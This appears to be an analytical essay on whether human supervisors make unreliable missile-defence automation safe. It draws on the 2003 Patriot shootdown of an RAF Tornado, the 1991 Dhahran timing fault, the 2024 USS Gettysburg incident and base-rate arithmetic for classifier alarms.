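# The safety of human-supervised systems with unreliable automation

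## What a human-supervised design is and why it might be safe

A human-supervised design is a system in which a person approves, watches or can stop what the automation does. Airliner cockpits and nuclear control rooms work this way, as do many missile batteries that defend cities and ships against air attack. The automation detects, classifies and advises faster than any crew could, and the person is there to catch its mistakes. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued for decades about how well people do that job. It is especially hard in air and missile defence, where the supervisor may have less than a minute to decide and people can die if the system fires at the wrong target or fails to fire at a real threat.

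*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the Iraq War in 2003. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Depending on how the crew has set such a system, it fires only if someone acts, or fires unless someone stops it. Either way, the crew must decide using only what the screen shows and what they can find out in the time left. Does giving a person the final decision make a system safe against such errors?

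Patriot is the U.S. Army's mobile air and missile defence system. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a firing battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter, where two operators sit at consoles. Aegis does similar work from cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated command and weapons-control system built around a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

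### Who decides, and at which stage

Engineers distinguish a person "in the loop", who must approve each action before the system takes it, from a person "on the loop", who can stop the system from acting but doesn't need to approve its actions. The Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise firing, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator halts it. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) calls the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception.

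In-the-loop and on-the-loop designs differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which the two designs are adjacent. At step five, in the loop, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, on the loop, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. If a confused or distracted crew does nothing, an in-the-loop system lets a real missile through, while an on-the-loop system launches in response to a false alarm, a report of a threat that is not there.

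*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, as Patriot's designers did.

Information gathering is almost wholly automatic, and nobody sits at the radar. The radar steers its beam electronically to search a set volume of airspace. When it finds an object, it opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, course and assigned identity. The radar also works with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends aircraft a radio signal that friendly ones should answer with a code.

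During analysis, the battery classifies each track as friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile, and ranks targets for engagement. Identification has its own setting, which can be automatic or manual. Bertuccelli says the crew can also learn more about an unknown aircraft by querying it, calling up its flight history, and asking outside sources such as airborne radar planes, if those are working.

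The two engagement modes differ in how the action is chosen. In semi-automatic mode, according to the U.S. Army manual, operators select and engage targets that the system has already detected and processed. In automatic mode, the system selects and engages targets, while operators mostly monitor it and can override it. Both modes carry out the shot automatically. The control station sends guidance data and launch timing to the launcher, an automatic countdown follows, and the radar steers the missile towards its target. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

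So switching between the modes changes only who makes the choice, which is one stage out of four. An operator in the loop who personally approves every shot still relies on a track that the automation gathered and, often, a label that the automation assigned.

### Authority and reliability

People arguing about automated weapons often confuse authority with reliability. Authority is what the automation may do without a person's approval, and reliability is the share of cases in which its output is correct. A Patriot crew can change the system's authority in a moment by turning a switch, but doing so doesn't change the software's accuracy.

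| | Reliable automation | Unreliable automation |
|---|---|---|
| Little authority: a person must approve | A correct label waits for approval. The cost is delay, or a person who wrongly refuses. | **A wrong label waits for approval. Safety depends on the person rejecting it.** |
| Much authority: the system acts unless stopped | The system fires at real threats without waiting for anyone. | The system fires at a friendly aircraft unless someone stops it in time. |

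Advocates of supervision promise that keeping the automation's authority low, as in the bold cell, allows it to be wrong without anybody dying. The cell below is the natural comparison, because a Patriot crew can move between the two by switching modes, with the same software and the same errors.

Reliability also depends on where the system works, so it is less fixed than the table suggests. Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode had come from, and the answer was Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard ran almost by itself once it had permission to start. Hawley thinks that was reasonable, given what a nuclear attack would mean and how much risk a country would accept to stop one. The army reused this logic in Patriot, which works lower down, in airspace full of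 ambiguous objects rather than empty sky, where mistakes of identity are much more likely.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues for putting human control and computer automation on two separate scales, so that a design can score high on both. Designers have long used a single scale from full human control to full automation, such as Sheridan's ten steps, on which more automation always means less human control. A phone camera scores high on both of Shneiderman's scales because it sets focus and aperture automatically, while the user previews the picture, decides when to take it and can touch the screen to correct the focus. A piano gives its player much control with little automation, while an airbag is highly automated and allows little human control because it must act before anyone could.

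The automation and human control scales differ from reliability and authority. Automation here means how much the machine does, regardless of how well it does it. Human control includes the right to approve an action, but Shneiderman also wants operators to understand the machine's state and the choices open to them. A Patriot operator who can authorize a shot but doesn't know why a track is labeled "missile" would have authority over the shot but little control in this sense.

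Shneiderman lists the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 among the disasters of "excessive autonomy", but the same paper groups defensive weapons with airbags as systems that leave no time for human intervention. Both statements can be true if the first is about aircraft and the second is about salvos of missiles, but one battery may face both at once, and the paper does not discuss that case. Its worked examples of high human control with high automation are mostly thermostats, lifts, dishwashers and cameras, where the user can see the result and usually try again. These examples show that the combination exists, but they are weak evidence that anyone can build it for a decision that takes seconds and cannot be undone. There is also no agreed way yet to measure levels of human control and automation, which Shneiderman lists as work for future research.

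### The case for a human supervisor

The simplest argument is that two judges are better than one. If the supervisor can reject a wrong label, a wrong shot needs two failures:

P(wrong shot) = P(wrong label) × P(person approves, given a wrong label)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the automation mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100. If the operator approves one in ten of those mistakes, the battery fires on one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If the operator approves nine in ten, it fires on nine in 1,000, barely fewer than the ten it would fire on without a supervisor. The benefit of supervision therefore depends on how often operators at their consoles approve the automation's mistakes. This rate is different from how often they misjudge in general, because it covers only cases where the machine has just misled them.

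Operators also know things that the software doesn't. They may have heard over the radio that a strike group is returning, or may see that a "missile" is behaving like a landing jet. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and outside context helps most when a situation is ambiguous. He adds that operators can resolve such cases if they have the time and expertise, a condition that advocates of supervision tend to overlook.

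An in-the-loop system also cannot act alone. A bad reading or a software fault may put a false missile on the screen, but it cannot launch anything without a human decision. Hawley and colleagues write that letting a computer launch nuclear weapons without human consent would be "totally unacceptable". Experimenters have tested whether withholding authority limits harm in ordinary work, with less clear-cut results.

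Giving automation little authority also carries risk, which is why automatic modes exist. A supervisor who hesitates over a correct warning has the same effect as a miss, where the system fails to report a real threat. Bertuccelli roughly estimated that thousands of people could die if a Patriot crew held fire, and fewer than ten if it shot down a friendly aircraft. The comparison leaves out how often each situation arises, which matters a great deal when many friendly aircraft are nearby. Still, it helps to explain why a crew that knows its radar sometimes shows false targets might leave the system in automatic.

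The case for supervision rests on three assumptions. The person must be able to notice the error, which is hard when a wrong label looks the same on the screen as a right one. The person must have time to doubt the label, check it and give an order before the missile arrives or the launcher fires. And the person must not depend on the same faulty data as the machine. An operator who checks a false track by looking at the display of that track has no independent evidence. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two safeguards that were counted as separate. It pushes the second term in the formula towards one.

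### Three views of supervision

One response to the Patriot shootdowns is to give operators more control. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that the system had run largely on automatic with crews trained to trust the software, and it asked for "more operator involvement and control". Shneiderman's framework supports the same response. In this view, designers and trainers had reduced capable operators to a minor role, which better displays, software and training can expand. The recommendation is practical and fits what happened, but it assumes that operators will use the added control well. Shneiderman concedes that this is difficult because people lose skills they seldom use and struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act.

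Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot missile system, considers those difficulties central. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". People are poor at watching for hours while nothing happens, and at maintaining situation awareness (the grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next) when the machine does most of the work. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley has seen officials treat little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement. He argues that a supervised system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever formal authority the crew has. He calls this a "dangerous middle ground", in which the automation still needs supervision that people can't reliably provide.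 Hawley proposes remedies, but he does not want to abolish automatic modes, because operators who had to approve each shot would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. He expects accidents to remain possible as long as the middle ground lasts.

Much of the work in human factors and systems safety holds that supervision can succeed under conditions that researchers can specify. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to weigh how reliable the automation is, how serious a failure would be, and how automating a task would affect the operator's workload, awareness, skills and readiness to check the automation. According to Hawley and colleagues, the three would keep people active in the process even if that meant giving up some of the performance that full automation promises in theory. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, writing about the control of unmanned vehicles, favour a high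 level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and treat the automation of decisions as a separate question. Hawley and colleagues add that the operator needs a coherent job. When designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, the remaining tasks may not fit together, and a person without a coherent job in normal operation is unlikely to step in well when something breaks.

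This third position is the easiest to reconcile with both the successes and the failures of supervised systems. That is also a reason for some suspicion, because after any accident somebody can find a condition that the crew or the designers did not meet. The position is useful only if engineers can state the conditions in advance and check them, but in missile defence one of the most important conditions, the time left to act, depends partly on the enemy.

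## How sensors and software mistake friendly aircraft for missiles

A Patriot system turns a radar echo into a labelled symbol on a screen before the operator approves or refuses an engagement. How much the operator's judgement helps depends on where errors in that process come from and how common they are among the alarms.

### From radar echo to label

The radar sends out pulses, and objects in the air reflect some back. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the U.S. Congress, each detection gives a single position, called a plot. The computer builds a track from a series of plots and works out the object's height, speed and direction.

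Plots can appear where there is no object. Bertuccelli lists "ghosting", the appearance of fictitious targets on operators' displays, among the problems of the 1991 Gulf War, and notes that simulators had not prepared the crews for it. Hawley attributes the false missile track that led to the loss of a U.S. Navy F/A-18 in April 2003 to radar interference. The computer can also drop a track or match plots to the wrong one. Hawley (2007) found in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that such faults were still too frequent when the army tested new Patriot software a few years later.

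The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and course with stored descriptions of threats. An anti-radiation missile flies fast and descends towards a radar, and a landing jet can briefly do the same if a battery's radar is near its approach path. Narrower criteria misclassify fewer friendly aircraft but may miss an unfamiliar missile.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) query should distinguish a friendly jet from a missile. IFF has five modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because neither a missile nor a friendly jet whose IFF equipment has lost power will reply. The query can also fail if the air-defense battery's crew has not loaded the current codes.

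Patriot's classification logic uses the lack of an IFF reply as one of the criteria for identifying a hostile missile. A crew that queries a supposed missile and gets no answer may think it has confirmed the label, but it has only repeated a test that helped produce the label.

Finally, the label appears on the screen. According to Bertuccelli, green means friendly, amber means unknown and red means hostile. In the engagement sequence in *Patriot Air Defense System*, a U.S. Army field manual, the hostile label makes a target eligible for a launch.

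### The loss of the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile struck ZG710, the second of two RAF Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The jet had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

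The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As ZG710 began to descend, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming directly at the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no response. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the Board found that they had complied with those rules.

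The classification software's criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Nothing in its account suggests that the software malfunctioned.

The reason the Tornado did not answer is less certain. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. The Board thought the most likely explanation was a power supply failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could follow it only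 if they knew about the failure.

The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the Board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, and the Board suspected that the battery's isolation had made the codes harder to get. It is unclear how much the missing codes mattered, since a power failure that disabled Mode 4 may have disabled Mode 1 as well.

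McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, reexamined this evidence and concluded that the battery had relied on one source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. The Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The transponder failure therefore removed both the software's main reason to doubt the label and the crew's main means of checking it. This is close to the common-cause failure that undermines the case for a second judge.

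The crew might have saved the aircraft by waiting. The Board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had and how the jet approached. Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide and the Board says one minute, but neither explains when they start counting. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes a descent much steeper than a normal landing, while the Board found that the jet had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. Both descriptions could be true of a wartime approach.

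Sources also disagree about whether a person fired the missile. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched it. U.S. Central Command's investigators also concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This wording suggests that the system was in semi-automatic mode. However, Bertuccelli's slides from the same month describe the shootdowns as "believed to be" in automatic mode. Hawley implies the same when he writes that, after the Tornado's loss, commanders put launchers on standby so that batteries could "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing at once.

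The word "autonomous" may have caused some of the confusion. The Board named autonomous operation as a contributory factor, but it was describing a battery cut off from its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean automatic firing.

The Board's version deserves the most weight because its members had witness statements from American personnel, but the public summary omits the engagement mode, so the mode remains uncertain. The crew either approved a wrong label in semi-automatic mode or failed to veto one in automatic mode. In both cases, they had little information beyond a threatening track, a hostile label and an unanswered query.

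### Known faults and the call for more control

The identification problems were long-standing. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said joint tests had exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. In November 2001, more than a year before the invasion, a senior Pentagon council told the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures and capabilities. One result was the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002).

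Patriot's software had also made classification errors in operational tests before the war. Hawley writes that the people responsible for the system assumed operators would compensate for these errors, but never tested that assumption.

In a summary published in January 2005, the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war. Many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the board's members were puzzled that it had never been robustly fixed. They also found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar planes lacked the links needed to share data and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone" even when its communications equipment had arrived.

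The panel did not consider Patriot a failure. It judged that Patriot had intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, though it called one interception only probable. None of the nine caused damage or loss of life. The problem was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, while its crews had spent 30 days among about 41,000 coalition sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft. Patriot was assigned to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles in this war, not aircraft.

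Besides more operator control, the panel wanted repairs to Mode 4, better data sharing, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The argument for control depends on these other measures, because with more control but no more information, the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had to interpret the same unanswered query. Greater control would have helped if it had brought better evidence or encouraged the crew to wait.

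The army later tightened its rules. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes an Army manual under which crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. This better protects friendly aircraft, but only if the system classifies them as aircraft. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the restriction would not have covered it.

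### Rare threats in a crowded sky

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. How far a crew should trust an alarm depends on the base rate, meaning how common real missiles are among everything the system examines:

Share of alarms that are real = real missiles detected ÷ (real missiles detected + friendly sorties × misclassification rate)

Two of the numbers below, nine missiles and about 41,000 sorties, come from the war in Iraq. The misclassification rates and the heavy attack in the last row are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes that the system detects every real missile and that each sortie causes at most one false alarm.

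| Real missiles | Friendly sorties | Sorties misclassified as missiles | False missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 41 | 18% |
| 900 | 41,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 41 | 96% |

If the software mistakes one in 1,000 friendly sorties for a missile, it classifies 99.9% of them correctly, yet more than four in five of its alarms are false. A crew would fire on 41 friendly aircraft if it approved every alarm, and would let nine missiles through if it refused them all. Half the alarms would be real if the error rate were about one in 4,600 friendly sorties.

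In the heavy attack, the same software with the same error rate gives alarms that are nearly always right, so trusting it would be sensible, at least until the attack ended. The Defense Science Board made a similar point when it called the Patriot's operating protocol a poor match for the conditions of the war.

The actual record is better than either invented rate. American Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 82% of their targets were missiles. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. The true misclassification rate may well have been higher, because that count omits jets that the system mislabelled but nobody fired on. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes one near miss, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired first, destroying the radar.

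The results behind these averages also differed by label. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only American engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it supports the Board's complaint that the criteria gave too little weight to what Iraq was likely to fire.

A single sortie can test the software many times, because an aircraft may pass several batteries and appear on each radar repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so a fault with a tiny chance of appearing in any one observation could still bring down an aircraft during the war. A jet that has a failed IFF transponder and is descending towards a radar adds far more to this risk than one that has a working transponder and is cruising far from any battery.

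Base rates help explain why Hawley cares so much that Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard. Safeguard's radar would not have picked up friendly aircraft at the edge of space, and most of its alarms would probably have been caused by a nuclear attack.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army's guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against conventional aircraft. In 1991, Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step of the engagement in semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. The army came home confident in automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

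Hawley also criticizes the mode for being mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while leaving the rest to the machine. A crew that needs automation for ballistic missiles may therefore have to accept more automation than it wants for other tracks.

### A missile that never reached the screen

Designers could reduce false alarms by narrowing the classification criteria, as the RAF Board wanted, but the system might then miss more real missiles. A human veto offers no protection against these misses, because an operator can only reject targets that the system presents.

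On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not fire at it. GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time, rather than to narrow criteria for classifying targets as missiles.

After detecting a possible Scud, the system calculated a range gate, the patch of sky where the missile should appear next. It processed only what it found inside the gate and treated an object there as a confirmed Scud. The calculation used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection, so a timing error moved the gate away from the missile.

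Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer could keep only 24 bits of it. Each count was therefore off by about one ten-millionth of a second, and these errors added up for as long as the system ran continuously. After eight hours the total was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the gate by 55 metres. After about 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, enough for the system to lose a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. By then the clock was off by about a third of a second and the gate by 687 metres.

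Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at one location. The US Army learned of the problem on 11 February from performance data that Israeli users had recorded on their own systems. American commanders had decided against using external recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The army released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

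Semi-automatic mode would not have helped, because the system had no confirmed target to show the crew. Human control could still have protected the barracks earlier, through maintenance and clear warnings. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so a crew that knew about the limit could have removed the error with a routine restart.

### What learned classifiers could change

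A learned classifier infers from examples which tracks are missiles and which are aircraft, instead of following criteria that programmers wrote by hand. The hope that better recognition would solve Patriot's problem predates the current generation of AI. Hawley wrote in 2007 that developers were already pursuing artificial intelligence and "non-cooperative target recognition", which identifies an aircraft without a reply from it. Such a method could in principle have helped the Tornado by supplying evidence that did not depend on the jet's transponder.

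As of 2026, there is still little public evidence of how well learned classifiers perform in air defence. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) begins with the Tornado and warns that the kind of misclassification once caused by engineering faults can now come from training data and model weights. This is a plausible account of where errors may arise, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often to expect them.

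The main worry is training data. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Brookings, argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and verify a system. The 2003 Iraq war, for example, involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties but only nine ballistic missiles, and very few known cases of an aircraft that looked like a missile.

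Recent losses show that misidentification is still a problem, though they provide little evidence about learned software. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s. When New Lines Magazine published *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) four days later, investigators had not yet explained the cause. Most suspicion had fallen on a Patriot battery, but anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. It was also unclear whether the F-15s' IFF had failed to reply or the Kuwaiti side had failed to recognise the replies. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment reported in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026).

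A better classifier would lower the misclassification rate in the formula, perhaps greatly, but it would not change the number of friendly aircraft for each real missile. For 99% of alarms to be real under the conditions of 2003, the classifier could mislabel no more than about one sortie in 450,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 1.35 million independent sorties without a single error, more than 30 times as many as the coalition flew. Testers could simulate that many sorties, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulations, which would have to include jets with failed transponders descending towards a battery.

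## Accidents in which a person decided to fire

The Tornado's loss is an imperfect test of human supervision, because accounts differ on whether the Patriot crew fired or failed to stop an automatic launch. Four other shootdowns are more direct tests. Official investigators found that a person decided to fire in the 1988, 2020 and 2024 cases, and a U.S. official told reporters the same about the 2026 case.

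| Case | What the equipment showed | What was there | What people believed | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown" contacts | U.S. Navy jets returning to their carrier | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Enough, according to investigators |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | An Iranian airliner | A fighter descending to attack | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
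| Flight 752, 2020 | A target apparently flying towards Tehran | An airliner leaving Tehran | A cruise missile | 10 seconds, according to an Iranian general |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Three U.S. F-15Es | Presumably hostile aircraft | Not public |

These cases cannot show how often supervision fails, because they include only mistakes that ended in a shot. Four wrong shots could come from five dangerous mistakes or from 5,000, and investigators seldom examine the mistakes that operators reject. Accident reports are more useful for explaining how someone with authority over a shot wrongly decided to fire. The person may have had no way to notice the error, too little time, or no evidence independent of the faulty data.

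### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone, then ejected when the missile turned towards them. The missile destroyed their jet. The second missile narrowly missed the other jet, and the ship targeted a third Super Hornet without firing on it. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025, and Marine Corps Times describes the investigation in detail.

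The Gettysburg commanded air defence for the Truman's strike group, the ships and aircraft that travel with the carrier. Its crew followed the air battle from the combat information center, the room where the Aegis system displays its tracks. The group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had retaliated sooner than the crew expected. A U.S. official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The group therefore fired on at least six objects, two of which were its own jets.

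Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas the Gettysburg's equipment failed to recognise the returning jets as friendly. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the team in the combat information center mistook them for cruise missiles.

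The team had reasons for that conclusion. The Gettysburg had not helped to plan the night's strikes, and members of the team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The air wing had written an air-defence briefing, but it did not reach every unit. After the early Houthi response, commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the group. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors with concerns. As the aircraft came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

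The Gettysburg crew was wrong about where the jets were, which would have made it hard to identify an unknown object approaching the carrier as a friendly jet. Outside knowledge is supposed to be one of a human supervisor's advantages, but this crew might have done better with no belief about the jets' location.

#### Faults the crew did not know about

The ship's IFF equipment should have corrected the mistake, but it had failed repeatedly during the deployment and was not working when the jets returned. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of symptoms. The display sometimes showed old IFF data or left out replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. At other times the system did not match replies with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Operators can easily overlook some of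 these failures, because old data can look current and a missing reply looks the same whether the aircraft is silent or the ship's equipment is broken.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

Suppose, for illustration, that one unknown contact in ten is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. Missiles never reply, and working IFF equipment gets a reply from 99 friendly jets in 100. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, so it raises the chance that the contact is a missile from 10% to about 92%. If the ship's own equipment is broken, every contact is silent and the chance stays at 10%, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will act as if it were 92%.

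Three other sources might have corrected the picture, but each had problems. Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had worked badly for weeks. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar surveillance plane, was also having trouble with its radar.

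It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., and the ship fired at 11:25 p.m. If these times are on the same clock, the link had been back for more than two hours, so the outage alone cannot explain the error. However, Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, explained the investigation in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* and said the ship also had trouble with the function that gives the precise location and identity of friendly participants. The link could therefore have been running without reliably showing where the jets were.

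These look like separate faults that happened to coincide, rather than a common-cause failure in the strict sense. But the crew made the same mistaken assumption about several of their safeguards. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. According to AP, they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The technology had labelled the jets "unknown", but the crew treated the lack of a friendly marking as information.

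#### Almost five minutes without an order

Some people in the strike group had evidence that the contacts were friendly. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks" on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Blue is the usual military colour for friendly forces. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." News of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off an engagement.

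The ship launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so an order in the third or fourth minute would have come too late to prevent either launch, though it could still have protected the third jet and anyone else in the air. Someone had to act within about a minute of the first launch to prevent the second. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have done so.

Accounts disagree about what saved the second jet. AP reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times says it "deactivated". The jet's crew told investigators that they accelerated with their afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. They would not have seen a command sent from the ship, so AP's account may also be true. If it is, someone on the Gettysburg aborted the missile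 in flight, and the last human safeguard worked for one of the two crews. Otherwise, the second crew survived because of their flying and luck.

Investigators found that watchstanders, the sailors on duty, had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" across the strike group, but failed to use "forceful backup", the Navy's phrase for speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague's mistake. However, the useful information was spread across several ships and people, and the captain who had to decide had what investigators called "low situational awareness". His team could not help him regain it. Involving more people in a decision adds little protection if they share the same mistaken view of the situation, or if the person with a more accurate view cannot reach the one who fires.

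#### Equipment or people

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), names three contributing factors, all human or organisational: too little integrated training, too little forceful backup on the cruiser and too little cohesion across the group. It does not mention an equipment fault in the Gettysburg case. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

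One of the officials who briefed reporters that day said that the Navy had found risky faults in Aegis software while more than 30 of its ships were in sustained combat operations. The official added that the difficulty in getting IFF to work with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million on repairs.

The investigation supports both explanations. In a passage quoted by TWZ, it lists the condition of the IFF and Link 16 equipment alongside the crew's poor proficiency, then concludes that the captain could have understood and reduced both problems. Most outlets quote its judgment that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

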